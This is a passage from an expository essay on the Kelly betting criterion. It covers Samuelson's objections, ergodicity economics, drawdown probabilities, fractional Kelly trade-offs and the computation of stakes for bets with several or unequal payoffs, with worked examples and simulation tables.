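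Samuelson's article treats separately a utility function that has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth. With such a function, a Kelly bettor's expected utility approaches the limit as the number of bets grows, but on the 60% coin the same is true for anyone who stakes a fixed fraction between 0 and 0.389. Over a finite number of bets, no fixed fraction is exactly best, and the best strategy usually takes more risk than Kelly when wealth is low and less when it is high.

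### Growth as a goal

Few people seem to have made the claim that Samuelson refuted. Thorp found it in print in only two places. One was a footnote by the economist Henry Latané, who hedged it with a remark about approximations. The other was by Harry Markowitz, who developed the portfolio theory of trading off expected return against variance.

Markowitz concluded in the mid-1950s that a long-run investor who reinvests everything should maximise expected log wealth. After Samuelson and the economist Jan Mossin published their counterexamples, Markowitz replied that the investor in them "acts absurdly" when the sequence of bets is long enough. He likened this investor to someone who would pay any price to play the St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles with each toss until a coin lands heads and the expected payout is infinite. He argued that utility must have an upper bound to avoid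 this absurdity, and that his original conclusion would then stand.

Thorp sided with Samuelson on this point. He called the charge of absurdity "unsubstantiated and unreasonable" and noted that maximising a utility such as −1/W, which has an upper bound, still means betting a different fraction. He and Robert Whitley had also proved that any two utility functions that increase with wealth at a diminishing rate, and are not just rescaled versions of each other, lead to different choices in at least one single-period investment, so no one strategy can suit everyone.

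*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) quotes a later, more modest claim by Markowitz: if portfolio P eventually overtakes portfolio Q for good with probability one, "surely one can say P does better than Q in the long run". Markowitz added that an investor with a finite life and money to spend soon need not prefer P. The long-run claim is hard to dispute, but it is mostly about how to use the phrase "in the long run".

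Thorp defended maximising the expected logarithm of wealth as a way to reach particular goals, without relying on anyone's utility function. These goals included almost certainly ending up richer than with any essentially different strategy, and reaching a distant target quickly. He thought they suited most institutional fund managers, and rich families who spend little of their wealth, but not every investor. He also admitted that the usefulness of the guarantee depends on how quickly the probability of ending up richer approaches one, and that much work on this remained.

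Samuelson also objected that choosing whichever strategy is more likely to finish ahead can produce circular preferences. Thorp illustrates this with three dice. Die X has a 3 on every face, Y has four 4s and two 1s, and Z has two 5s and four 2s. Z beats Y with probability 5/9, Y beats X with probability 2/3, and X beats Z with probability 2/3. Thorp replies that circles cannot occur when each win is almost certain. If strategy X beats Y with probability 1 − a, and Y beats Z with probability 1 − b, then X beats Z with probability at least 1 − a − b. This rules out circles over very long sequences of bets, but the bound is weak over a hundred bets, because a Kelly bettor is then far from certain to be ahead of a sensible rival.

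Ziemba, who corresponded with Samuelson on the subject, accepts Samuelson's objections as theoretically correct but denies that they count against using the method. He illustrates Samuelson's warning about bad luck with a simulation of 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. In 1,000 runs, full Kelly betting ended ahead in 870 and multiplied the starting capital by more than 100 in 166 of them. In the worst run, it turned $1,000 into $18.

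Samuelson's Tom, Dick and Harriet come from the same correspondence, and *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing*, by Ziemba and MacLean, arranges them by their utility. Tom has square-root utility, Dick has logarithmic utility and Harriet has −1/W, where W is wealth. Samuelson thought Harriet, who bets roughly half Kelly, fitted the evidence on real investors well. Ziemba and MacLean say that Tom bets too much, since smaller stakes would give him both more growth and more security. But his bets are a mistake only if he wants growth and security rather than the highest expected square root of his wealth.

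This dispute involves two separate arguments for Kelly betting. A person with logarithmic utility should stake the Kelly fraction whether they make one bet or a million, and needs no theorem about the long run. A person who wants growth for its own sake can rely on the theorems without having logarithmic utility, but has to accept that they don't settle every question about a finite number of bets. Ziemba cites work by David Luenberger that makes the preference for growth precise by ranking infinite sequences of wealth. In the simplest case, the ranking ignores the results of any finite number of bets and leads to maximising the expected logarithm. If investors also care about variability, they trade the average growth of log wealth against its variance.

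In *Investing is Compression*, Stiffelman (2026) credits the information theorist Thomas Cover with showing that Kelly's method is "the uniquely optimal way to invest" because it maximises long-term wealth, minimises the risk of ruin and wins in competition. The growth claim is correct, and so is the competitive claim if the preliminary gamble is included. The claim about ruin is wrong if ruin means a deep loss, because a bettor who stakes half the Kelly fraction is less likely ever to lose half their money than one who stakes the full fraction.

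### One bettor over time or many bettors at once

Some critics of Samuelson object to taking averages over outcomes that almost nobody will experience. Aurell, Baviera and colleagues argue in *Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* that agents who follow a non-logarithmic utility will almost surely finish with less utility, by their own criterion, than if they had maximised growth. Only in an infinitely large group would a few members do well enough to raise the average.

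For example, a square-root bettor who stakes 38.5% on each of 1,000 tosses gets about half of their expected utility from runs with at least 692 wins. The chance of such a run is about one in a billion. It is fair to doubt that anyone wants to give up a near-certain fortune for that, but this is a doubt about whether square-root utility describes a real person, which the mathematics cannot resolve. The objection is less persuasive against the cautious bettor, whose decision depends on losing runs that a person could easily meet in a lifetime of betting. Aurell and colleagues acknowledge that the time available may be too short for the growth argument, and say this has to be decided case by case.

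The physicist Ole Peters developed a similar argument into a programme called ergodicity economics, which includes a 2016 paper with Murray Gell-Mann. A quantity is ergodic if its average over many parallel copies equals its average over time in a single copy. Wealth under repeated proportional bets is not ergodic, as the gap between its mean and median shows, but the change in log wealth per bet is. Peters therefore derives the logarithm from how wealth compounds rather than from people's preferences about money. For bets that add or subtract fixed sums, the same reasoning leads to maximising expected dollars.

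Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied in 2020 that expected utility theory had never assumed ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions according to a person's preferences, and works equally well for a gamble that happens only once. They seem right about the theory. Peters gives a reason to care about growth over time, but does not prove that other preferences are errors.

A team in Copenhagen led by David Meder tested whether people adapt to the way wealth changes. A small group of volunteers chose between gambles that added or subtracted money in one session and gambles that multiplied their wealth in another. They were more averse to risk with the multiplicative gambles, where their choices were close to those of a person with logarithmic utility. This agrees with Peters's prediction and suggests better human judgement than Haghani and Dewey's coin game did. It doesn't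 answer Samuelson's objection, which was about how people ought to choose.

### A target with a deadline

Some bettors need a particular sum by a particular date, and anything less is useless to them. Neither the growth rate nor a smooth utility function captures this goal, and betting the Kelly fraction can leave them no chance of reaching it. Suppose someone has $100, needs $200 and can make three bets on the 60% coin. At the Kelly stake of 20%, even three wins produce only $172.80.

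The best plan gives a 64.8% chance of success. It stops on reaching $200, and otherwise stakes these amounts:

| Bets left | Wealth | Stake | Chance of reaching $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 | $50 | 64.8% |
| 2 | $150 | $50 | 84% |
| 2 | $50 | $50 | 36% |
| 1 | $100 | $100 | 60% |

A bettor with $100 should stake half of it when three bets remain, but all of it when one remains. With two bets left, a bettor with $50 should stake all of it, and one with $150 should stake a third.

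No plan can do better because $100 can cover only four of the eight possible sequences of three tosses. Starting with $25 and betting the whole amount on each toss of a chosen sequence yields $200 if that sequence occurs and loses the $25 if it does not. The four most likely sequences are those with at least two wins, and their combined probability is 0.216 + 3 × 0.144 = 0.648. The five-toss plan that beat Kelly's median works the same way, covering 11 of 32 sequences.

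Breiman solved the general problem by ranking the sequences like this. He also proved that as the number of bets increases, the Kelly bettor's chance of finishing at or above a target approaches the best possible chance, and the largest gap for any target shrinks to zero. However, the gap closes slowly. With 100 tosses of the 60% coin and a target of $749, the Kelly bettor's median, the Kelly bettor has a 54% chance of finishing with at least that much, against about 82% for the best plan. With 10,000 tosses and the Kelly median again as the target, the gap is still about seven percentage points.

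The best plan for 100 tosses is more likely to reach the target than Kelly betting, but if it fails, it usually leaves nothing or almost nothing. A Kelly bettor who wins 55 tosses instead of 60 misses the $749 target but still has $99 to bet with.

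## How far results stray over a finite number of bets

A bettor who stakes the Kelly fraction on the 60% coin expects 60 wins in 100 tosses and needs 56 to finish ahead. The standard deviation of the number of wins is √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 4.9, so a result just over one standard deviation below the mean leaves the bettor behind. A smaller stake makes overall losses rarer and smaller, but it also slows growth.

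### The spread of final wealth

Log growth after n bets is approximately normal with mean n g(f) and variance n v(f), where the log-variance v(f) is pq [ln((1 + f)/(1 − f))]². For small stakes the logarithm is close to 2f, so doubling the stake roughly doubles the swings in log wealth. The bettor finishes behind when log growth is negative, and

P(W_n < W_0) ≈ Φ(−√n g(f) / √v(f))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At f = 0.2 and n = 100, the mean is 2.01 and the standard deviation 1.99, which gives a chance of about 16%. At f = 0.1 they are 1.50 and 0.98, and the chance is about 6%.

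The table compares these estimates with exact binomial probabilities. It also shows what $100 becomes with 52, 60 and 68 wins, a range that covers about 92% of runs.

| Fraction | Behind after 100 bets (normal) | Behind (exact) | 52 wins | 60 wins | 68 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.7% | 4.2% | $108 | $240 | $535 |
| 0.10 | 6.3% | 6.4% | $90 | $450 | $2,241 |
| 0.20 | 15.5% | 17.9% | $29 | $749 | about $19,200 |
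| 0.30 | 31.3% | 30.3% | $3 | $437 | about $62,000 |

The normal estimate is least accurate at f = 0.2 because 55 wins leave the bettor with $98.63, just short of breaking even. All the runs with exactly 55 wins, 4.8% of the total, therefore count as losses, but the estimate uses the break-even point of 55.03 wins as its cutoff and so includes only about half of them. Moving the cutoff to 55.5 gives 17.9%, which matches the exact figure.

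When the edge is smaller, the risk of being behind persists over more bets. Thorp calculates the chance of being behind after 10,000 bets on a 51% coin as 6.7% at half Kelly, 15.9% at full Kelly and 30.9% at one and a half times Kelly. These figures are close to those for 100 tosses of the 60% coin, because with an edge one tenth as large, it takes a hundred times as many bets to bring the risk down to the same level.

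By the normal estimate, a full Kelly bettor on the 60% coin needs about 263 bets to have a 95% chance of being ahead, while a half Kelly bettor needs about 116.

### Losses along the way

Some bettors who finish ahead lose much of their money first. The chance of ever falling to a given share of starting wealth has a simple upper bound. Whenever the growth rate is positive, there is a positive number k for which

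E[(1 + f r)^(−k)] = p(1 + f)^(−k) + q(1 − f)^(−k) = 1

Consider the quantity (W_n / W_0)^(−k), which is large when wealth is small. Each toss multiplies it by a factor with mean 1, so its expected value stays at 1. Now suppose the bettor stops as soon as wealth falls to a share a of its starting value, or lower. Stopping leaves the expected value at 1, and every stopped run contributes at least a^(−k). So 1 is at least a^(−k) times the probability of stopping, and

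P(wealth ever falls to a W_0 or below) ≤ a^k

At the Kelly fraction, k equals 1, because p/(2p) + q/(2q) = 1. At half Kelly on the 60% coin, k is about 3.03. The chance of ever losing half the starting money is therefore at most 50% at full Kelly and 12% at half Kelly. The bound a^k is fairly tight. Wealth is above aW_0 just before the loss that first takes it to that level or below, and that loss can take it no lower than (1 − f)aW_0, so the true probability is more than [(1 − f)a]^k. For losing half the starting money, the probability is between 40% and 50% at full Kelly, and between 9% and 12% at half Kelly.

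For small edges, the exponent k is close to 2/c − 1, where c is the stake as a multiple of the Kelly fraction. It is about 7 at quarter Kelly and about 1/3 at one and a half times Kelly. Thorp gets nearly the same result by treating log wealth as a continuous random process, which gives the exponent 2g(f)/v(f).

The same quantity gives the chance of doubling the starting money before halving it, which Ziemba and MacLean plot for a blackjack player with a 2% edge. Ignoring any overshoot, the quantity equals 2^(−k) in runs that double first and 2^k in runs that halve first. The average of these two values, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the expected value of 1, so the chance of doubling first is 2^k / (2^k + 1). This chance is two in three at full Kelly, eight in nine at half Kelly, and one in two at double Kelly, where k is zero.

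A bettor's chance of losing a given percentage of wealth does not fall as wealth grows. A Kelly bettor who has turned $100 into $10,000 still has a 40% to 50% chance of later falling to $5,000 or less. Investors usually measure such losses from the highest wealth reached so far, and large losses from that peak are certain if betting goes on long enough. Four losses in a row cut a Kelly bettor's wealth by 59%, and the average wait for such a run on the 60% coin is 63 tosses. At half Kelly, it takes seven losses in a row to cut wealth by more than half, and the average wait is about 1,000 tosses.

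*On Kelly Betting* (Hsieh and Barmish, 2017) gives an extreme example with a coin that wins 99% of the time. The Kelly stake is 98% of wealth, so a single loss leaves the bettor with 2% of their current wealth, and the chance of at least one loss in 252 bets is 92%. Yet the chance of ever falling to 2% of starting wealth is at most 2%, because the first loss usually comes after many wins, each of which nearly doubles the bettor's money.

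### Choosing a stake from a limit on losses

A bettor may prefer to decide first how much risk of loss is tolerable, and then find the stake that grows fastest within that limit. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, consider a limit of the form "the chance of ever falling below a share a of starting wealth must be less than b". The exact chance depends on the stake in a complicated way, so they use the bound instead. They set k = ln b / ln a, which makes a^k equal to b, and maximise the growth rate subject to

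E[(1 + f r)^(−k)] ≤ 1

Any stake that passes this test meets the limit. For a single bet with two outcomes, the bettor first tries the Kelly fraction. If it fails, the bettor lowers the stake until the two sides of the test are equal. A computer can find this stake by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

In the paper's example, the chance of losing more than 30% must stay below 10%, so k = ln 0.1 / ln 0.7 = 6.46. On the 60% coin this allows a stake of about 5.4% of wealth, which is 27% of the Kelly fraction and gives 47% of the maximum growth. The same stake keeps the chance of losing half the starting money below 0.5^6.46, or about 1.1%. The bound is conservative, because the true chance of a 30% loss at this stake is between 7% and 10%.

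With only one coin, this method always leads to some fraction of the Kelly bet. With several simultaneous bets, it can also change their relative sizes. Busseti and colleagues tested it on 19 simultaneous bets with 100 possible joint outcomes, simulating 10,000 paths of 100 rounds. The Kelly bets grew at 0.062 a round but had a 40% chance of a loss of more than 30%. With k tuned to bring that simulated risk down to 10%, the bets grew at 0.047 a round, compared with about 0.035 for Kelly bets scaled down to the same risk. In a second test, with returns more like those of a financial portfolio, scaling down did just as well. The simulations stopped after 100 rounds, so they somewhat understate the chance of ever losing that much.

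### How long a goal takes

For a distant goal of x times the starting wealth, the expected number of bets is about ln x / g(f). Hakobyan and Lototsky add a normal approximation for the spread around this mean. It gives the number of bets a variance of about

ln x × v(f) / g(f)³

For a tenfold gain on the 60% coin, a Kelly bettor needs 114 bets on average, with a standard deviation of 105. A half Kelly bettor needs 153 on average, with a standard deviation of 81. The normal curve approximates the number of bets poorly when the goal is this close, since it would give the Kelly bettor a 14% chance of reaching the goal in a negative number of bets. The true distribution is lopsided. Half of Kelly bettors reach the goal within roughly 80 to 90 bets, while a minority take several hundred.

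For small edges, the variance formula has its minimum at exactly half Kelly. Staking more makes the time less predictable because the swings are larger. Staking much less also makes it less predictable, because growth is so slow that each run of bad luck takes many bets to recover from. The spread relative to the mean, however, keeps shrinking as the stake falls.

A bettor who can stop on reaching the goal is more likely to succeed than one whose wealth counts only on a fixed date. Thorp considers a bettor who aims to double their money over 10,000 bets on a coin that wins 51% of the time. Staking the Kelly fraction, 2% of wealth, gives a 92.1% chance of having doubled the money at some point, but only a 74.3% chance of finishing with at least double. Staking 1.17% lowers the first chance slightly, to 91.4%, and raises the second to 79.5%.

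### Weighing growth against variance

Hakobyan and Lototsky propose two measures that take both growth and luck into account. The asymptotic Sharpe ratio divides the growth rate by the standard deviation of one step in log wealth:

SR(f) = g(f) / √v(f)

The ratio SR(f) is the average log growth per bet at stake f divided by its standard deviation, and is named after the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare average return with risk. The chance of being behind after n bets is approximately Φ(−√n SR(f)), so a higher ratio means a lower chance of being behind. On the 60% coin, the ratio is 0.101 at full Kelly and 0.153 at half Kelly, and it rises to 0.204 as the stake shrinks to nothing. Maximising the ratio therefore doesn't help in choosing a stake on a coin, because a smaller stake always has a higher ratio.

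Their other measure subtracts a penalty for variance from growth:

g(f) − γ v(f)

The bettor chooses γ, which sets how much growth to give up for a reduction in variance. For the coin, setting the derivative to zero gives

p − q − f = 4γpq ln((1 + f)/(1 − f))

When γ = 0, the best stake is the Kelly fraction, and any larger γ gives a smaller stake. For small edges, the best stake is about the Kelly fraction divided by 1 + 2γ, so γ = 1/2 gives roughly half Kelly. This is also close to the best stake under the power utility −1/W.

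Hakobyan and Lototsky work through a 75% coin with γ = 1. The Kelly fraction is 0.5 and the penalised rule gives about 0.198, so the stake falls by 60%. They mistakenly give the fall as "nearly 30%". Growth falls by 38%, from 0.131 to 0.080, where they report about 30%. Log-variance falls by 87%, from 0.226 to 0.030, in line with their figure of nearly 90%. The trade-off is still attractive for a cautious bettor, even with the larger loss of growth.

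Log-variance rises steadily with the stake, so the rule is equivalent to setting a maximum log-variance and growing wealth as fast as possible within it. Every fractional Kelly stake is the best choice for some maximum. The rule therefore adds no new strategies for betting on a coin, and the bettor still has to decide how much variance to accept. A limit on the chance of losing half the money may be easier to choose than a value of γ.

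### Seven hundred favourable bets

The 700-bet simulation that Ziemba used in his reply to Samuelson dates from a 1986 book with Donald Hausch. At each step the simulated bettor faces one of five bets, all with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. They range from an even-money bet with a 57% chance of winning to a 5-to-1 bet with a 19% chance. The Kelly stake is 14% of wealth for the even-money bet and 2.8% for the 5-to-1 bet. Here are the results of 1,000 runs, each starting with $1,000.

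| Result | Full Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Median | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Mean | $48,135 | $13,069 |
| Highest | $483,883 | $111,770 |
| Runs above $500 | 916 | 990 |
| Runs above $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Runs above $10,000 | 598 | 480 |
| Runs above $50,000 | 302 | 30 |
| Runs above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

Full Kelly bettors failed to make a profit in 130 runs, compared with 46 for half Kelly bettors. They lost at least half their money in 84 runs, compared with 10 for half Kelly bettors.

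Most of the table agrees with the normal approximation for log wealth, which predicts medians of about $16,900 for full Kelly and $8,400 for half Kelly, with 12% and 4% of runs, respectively, failing to make a profit. But the largest wins seem to be missing. At full Kelly, about 23% of runs should finish above $100,000, and about 8% above the highest figure in the table.

Ziemba also reports a later simulation of the same model, with 2,000 runs at each of five stakes. Its results fit the theory much better, and the highest final wealth at full Kelly was $319 million.

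| Share of Kelly staked | Lowest final wealth | No profit | Lost half or more | Above $10,000 | Above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | $4 | 12.4% | 7.3% | 59% | 24% |
| Three quarters | $56 | 7.3% | 3.2% | 59% | 14% |
| Half | $111 | 3.5% | 0.8% | 46% | 2.5% |
| Quarter | $513 | 2.2% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Eighth | $587 | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three-quarter Kelly bettors made at least ten times their money as often as full Kelly bettors did, and had less than half as many severe losses. Full Kelly was better only for reaching much larger gains. No quarter Kelly bettors lost half their money, but hardly any multiplied it by ten.

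### Full Kelly, half Kelly or less

The next table shows the trade-off for the 60% coin. The last column gives the average number of bets needed for a tenfold gain, with its standard deviation.

| Share of Kelly staked | Fraction | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever losing half the starting money | Bets to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 0.05 | 43% | 0.5–0.7% | 263 ± 91 |
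| Half | 0.10 | 75% | 9–12% | 153 ± 81 |
| Three quarters | 0.15 | 94% | 24–31% | 122 ± 87 |
| Full | 0.20 | 100% | 40–50% | 114 ± 105 |
| One and a half | 0.30 | 73% | 72–80% | 156 ± 257 |

Cutting the stake from full to three-quarter Kelly reduces growth by only 6% and the risk of losing half the money by over a third. Cutting it to half Kelly reduces growth by another 19 percentage points and brings the risk down to around one in ten. Going from half to quarter Kelly reduces growth by a further 32 points and nearly eliminates the risk.

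Half Kelly is a sensible compromise for many people, but it lowers the chance of a large gain as well as the chance of a large loss. After 100 tosses, a bettor who started with $100 has a 9% chance of holding less than $50 at full Kelly and a 2% chance at half Kelly. The chance of holding more than $1,000 is 46% at full Kelly and 24% at half Kelly. Someone who needs a large gain and can bear the losses has a reason to stake more than half Kelly.

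A half Kelly bettor takes 134 bets to reach the log growth that a full Kelly bettor expects after 100, but the standard deviation around it is 1.14 instead of 1.99. For the same expected growth, the spread at a share c of Kelly is √(c/(2 − c)) times the full Kelly spread, which is 38% at quarter Kelly. A bettor with enough time can therefore make the spread as small as they like by staking less. Thorp states that no stake, however small, can halve the spread around a given amount of growth, but his calculation makes the spread increase in proportion to time, when it actually increases with the square root of time.

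In Thorp's experience, most cautious gamblers and investors who use the Kelly fraction find large losses uncomfortably frequent and prefer to stake somewhat less, which also protects them if they have overestimated their edge. Ziemba cut his stakes much further when trading futures to exploit the tendency of small companies' shares to do better around the turn of the year. The full Kelly stake was nearly 75% of wealth, but he and a colleague used a quarter of that because of transaction costs, margin requirements and other uncertainties. His later positions were about 15% of the full Kelly stake.

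## Bets with more than two payoffs or unequal ones

The chance of winning fully describes an even-money coin toss, but most real bets also differ in what they pay. A 5-to-1 bet pays a profit of five times the stake if it wins, and a share price can rise or fall by almost any percentage. The Kelly fraction is still the value of f that maximises E[ln(1 + f r)], but the formula p − q no longer gives it.

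### Winning b or losing a

Suppose each unit staked wins b with probability p and loses a with probability q. The growth rate is

g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − af)

Its slope is zero when pb/(1 + bf) = qa/(1 − af), which gives

f* = (pb − qa)/(ab) = p/a − q/b

The numerator pb − qa is the edge. For the 5-to-1 bet with a 19% chance of winning in Ziemba's simulation, the formula gives 0.19 − 0.81/5 = 0.028, the 2.8% stake quoted earlier.

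A loss multiplies wealth by 1 − af, so f must be below 1/a for the bettor to have any money left. If the rules allow betting on the other side, f can be negative, but it must stay above −1/b. The Kelly fraction of a favourable bet is always within this range. Multiplying the Kelly formula by a gives af* = p − qa/b, so the share of wealth at risk is less than the chance of winning.

In a casino, a is normally 1. Thorp defends the more general formula by noting that investors who buy on credit or sell short can lose much more than they bet. Values of a below 1 are also common, since few shares lose all their value in a day. Tepelyan and Lam (2026), in *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws*, point out that the choice of unit is only a convention. Holding $10 of an asset that can lose at most 10% is equivalent to a $1 bet that can lose everything.

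The maximum growth rate depends on a and b only through their ratio. If p_0 = a/(a + b) is the winning probability at which the bet would break even, then

g(f*) = p ln(p/p_0) + q ln(q/(1 − p_0))

Lototsky and Pollok identify the growth rate at the best stake as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which information theorists use to measure how far one set of probabilities is from another. Growth is therefore fast when the true chance of winning is far above the break-even chance. Doubling both payoffs halves the best stake and leaves this growth rate unchanged.

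The Kelly fraction can exceed 1 when a loss takes only part of the stake. In Lototsky and Pollok's example, a bet gains 50% or loses 10% of the stake with equal probability, so f* = 0.5/0.1 − 0.5/0.5 = 4. At this fraction, a bettor with $100 borrows $300 and stakes $400, and after repaying the loan has $300 following a win or $60 following a loss. If borrowing is free, growth is 0.294 per bet, compared with 0.150 when staking only the original $100. Growth falls to zero at f = 8, and at f = 10 a single loss takes everything.

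In general, f* exceeds 1 when p is above a(1 + b)/(a + b), which is 25% in this example. A bettor who can't borrow should then stake everything, because the growth rate is still increasing with f at f = 1.

### Any number of payoffs

Now let r take any number of values, none below −1. Wealth has a finite growth rate at fraction f if E|ln(1 + f r)| is finite. When f is below 1, one bet can lower log wealth by at most |ln(1 − f)|, so this condition fails only if very large gains are too likely.

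The slope of the growth curve is

g′(f) = E[r/(1 + f r)]

and the second derivative, −E[r²/(1 + f r)²], is negative. As with the coin, the curve has a single peak, and if the peak lies strictly between 0 and 1, the Kelly fraction is the only solution of

E[r/(1 + f r)] = 0

The denominator is the bettor's wealth after the bet, as a multiple of wealth before it. Dividing each return by this multiple gives losses more weight than gains of the same size, because losses leave the bettor with less wealth.

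Two tests locate the solution before any calculation:

- At f = 0 the slope is E[r], the edge. If this is zero or negative, the best stake is zero.
- At f = 1 the slope is E[r/(1 + r)]. If this is negative, the solution is below 1. If it is positive, the bettor should stake everything, or borrow if possible. A bet that can lose the whole stake always has a slope of minus infinity here, so it never justifies staking everything.

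Consider a bet that returns +2, +0.5 or −1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Its edge is 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2, and it can lose the whole stake, so f* is between 0 and 1. The equation to solve is

0.4/(1 + 2f) + 0.2/(1 + 0.5f) − 0.4/(1 − f) = 0

Bisection evaluates the slope at the midpoint of the interval and keeps the half that contains the solution. A positive slope means the stake is too small, and a negative one means it is too large.

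| Fraction tried | Slope | Solution lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.440 | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.089 | 0 and 0.25 |
| 0.125 | +0.051 | 0.125 and 0.25 |
| 0.1875 | −0.019 | 0.125 and 0.1875 |
| 0.15625 | +0.016 | 0.15625 and 0.1875 |
| 0.171875 | −0.001 | 0.15625 and 0.171875 |

Ten steps narrow the interval to about 0.001. Newton's method is faster because it also uses the curvature. It replaces each guess f with

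f + E[r/(1 + f r)] / E[r²/(1 + f r)²]

Starting from zero, Newton's method gives 0.1538 and then 0.1708, which is correct to four decimal places. A Newton step can overshoot to a stake that risks ruin, so it is safer to switch to bisection whenever a step leaves the interval known to contain the solution.

In this case the answer can be checked by hand, because clearing the fractions leaves the quadratic f² + f − 0.2 = 0, which gives f* = (√1.8 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.171. The growth rate is 0.0166, and typical wealth doubles in about 42 bets. With more possible returns, the polynomial has a higher degree, and a numerical method is usually the only practical choice.

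### When mean over variance goes wrong

A popular shortcut, which needs only the mean and variance of the return, replaces ln(1 + f r) with the first two terms of its series, f r − f²r²/2. The average of this expression is largest at f = E[r]/E[r²], which is also the first Newton step from zero. When the edge is small, E[r²] is close to the variance, so the rule becomes the mean divided by the variance. *On Feedback Control in Kelly Betting* (2020) explains that the approximation is attractive because it turns the problem into a quadratic one with an explicit solution.

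For the three-payoff bet, the shortcut of dividing mean by variance gives a stake of 0.159 instead of 0.171, which reduces growth by less than 1%. The shortcut fails for a bet that gains 10% with probability 0.95 and loses the whole stake with probability 0.05. The mean is 0.045 and the variance 0.0575, so the shortcut gives a stake of 0.78, while the exact formula gives 0.95 − 0.05/0.1 = 0.45. Growth per bet is 0.0119 at the exact stake. It is −0.0048 at the shortcut stake, because that stake is above the zero-growth fraction of about 0.744. A bettor who follows the shortcut will typically lose half their money every 145 bets or so.

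The problem is that the mean and variance don't capture skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution. Skewness is negative when the rare results are large losses. The next table compares this bet with two others that have the same mean and variance, so the shortcut gives 0.78 for all three.

| Possible returns | Skewness | Exact fraction | Growth at exact fraction | Growth at 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
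| +0.10 (95%), −1 (5%) | −4.1 | 0.45 | 0.0119 | −0.0048 |
| +0.285 (50%), −0.195 (50%) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.0179 | 0.0179 |
| +1.09 (5%), −0.01 (95%) | +4.1 | 4.13 | 0.0452 | 0.0234 |

The shortcut is almost perfect for the symmetric bet. For the third bet, using it forgoes about half the growth available to someone who can borrow, because the large variance comes from an unlikely large gain. The next term in the series is f³E[r³]/3, which is negative for the first bet and positive for the third. Including it lowers the first bet's recommended stake from 0.76 (the mean divided by E[r²]) to 0.53, which is much better but still too high, because the later terms also matter when a single loss can take most of the bettor's wealth.

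Tepelyan and Lam rewrite the exact formula for a two-outcome bet that can lose the whole stake in terms of its mean m and variance σ²:

f* = m / (m + σ²/(1 + m))

This is close to m/σ² only if the edge is small compared with the variance. Even with an edge of 4.5%, the two terms in the denominator are 0.045 and 0.055, so m/σ² leaves out nearly half of the denominator. The approximation improves if a bettor splits risk into many small bets, and it becomes exact in the limit of continuous trading.

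Hsieh and Barmish studied a more generous version of the same bet, with five percentage points added to each payoff, so that it gains 15% with probability 0.95 and loses 95% with probability 0.05. The exact stake is 0.667, which gives a growth rate of 0.0404. The shortcuts give stakes of 1.43 (mean over E[r²]) and 1.65 (mean over variance), and a single loss at either would leave the bettor in debt. Capping the stake at 1 prevents debt, but the growth rate is then −0.017, the lowest for any stake between 0 and 1.

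They also found that the shortcut can recommend a smaller stake when a bet improves. Suppose a bet has an 80% chance of winning and otherwise loses the whole stake. As the payoff for a win rises from 0.81 to 2 per unit staked, the shortcut's fraction, the mean divided by E[r²], falls from 0.62 to 0.41, while the exact fraction rises from 0.55 to 0.70. The shortcut's fraction falls because the larger win increases E[r²], which the shortcut treats as risk. Since a computer can solve the exact equation almost instantly, there is little reason to use the shortcut when the possible returns are known and some are large.

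### Rare losses and the limit on the stake

A drawback of the exact method is that the worst possible loss limits the stake, however unlikely that loss is. Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner (2017), in *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative*, consider a bet that wins the stake with probability 1 − ε and loses 100 times the stake with probability ε. The Kelly fraction stays below 1% even as ε approaches zero. If ε is one in a thousand, the fraction is about 0.9%.

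Hsieh and colleagues contrast this with a bettor who estimates the odds from 50 past results. This bettor has a 95% chance of seeing no losses, and would then stake everything. They think staking everything is closer to common sense when losses are rare enough. But the first loss would leave the bettor owing 99 times their wealth. The argument is more convincing for someone who plans only a few bets and can walk away from the debt.

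The limit also makes the normal distribution a poor model for the return on a single bet. The distribution allows losses of any size, so every positive stake carries some risk of ruin, and the theoretical best stake is zero, however high the average return. When Hsieh and colleagues drew a million returns from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the best stake for that sample was about 20%. That figure depends on the worst draw, and a larger sample would probably contain a worse one.

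A better model keeps r above −1 by making 1 + r the exponential of a normal variable. Lototsky and Pollok show that the best stake is then strictly between 0 and 1 whenever the normal variable's mean is less than half its variance away from zero. If the mean is negative but within this range, someone who staked everything would lose money in the long run, but a small enough stake would still make their wealth grow.

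A simpler bet with the same property doubles the stake or halves it with equal probability. Staking everything gives zero growth, since a doubling and a halving cancel. The Kelly fraction is 0.5/0.5 − 0.5/1 = 0.5, and staking half of wealth each time gives a growth rate of 0.059. The Kelly fraction is one half whenever ln(1 + r) is distributed symmetrically around zero, because staking f and staking 1 − f then give the same growth rate.

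### Enormous gains

Very large gains cause much less trouble than very large losses, because the logarithm shrinks them. Lototsky and Pollok give an example in which the average return is infinite but the Kelly fraction is ordinary. Let r = η² − 1, where η has a standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with such heavy tails that it has no mean. Half of these bets lose money, while about 6% pay back more than 100 times the stake. The growth rate is

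g(f) = 2 ln(√f + √(1 − f))

The growth rate is greatest at f* = 1/2, where it equals ln 2, so typical wealth doubles with every bet. The best stake is one half because η and 1/η have the same distribution, which makes ln(1 + r) symmetric around zero. Even a 1% stake gives about a quarter of the maximum growth rate.

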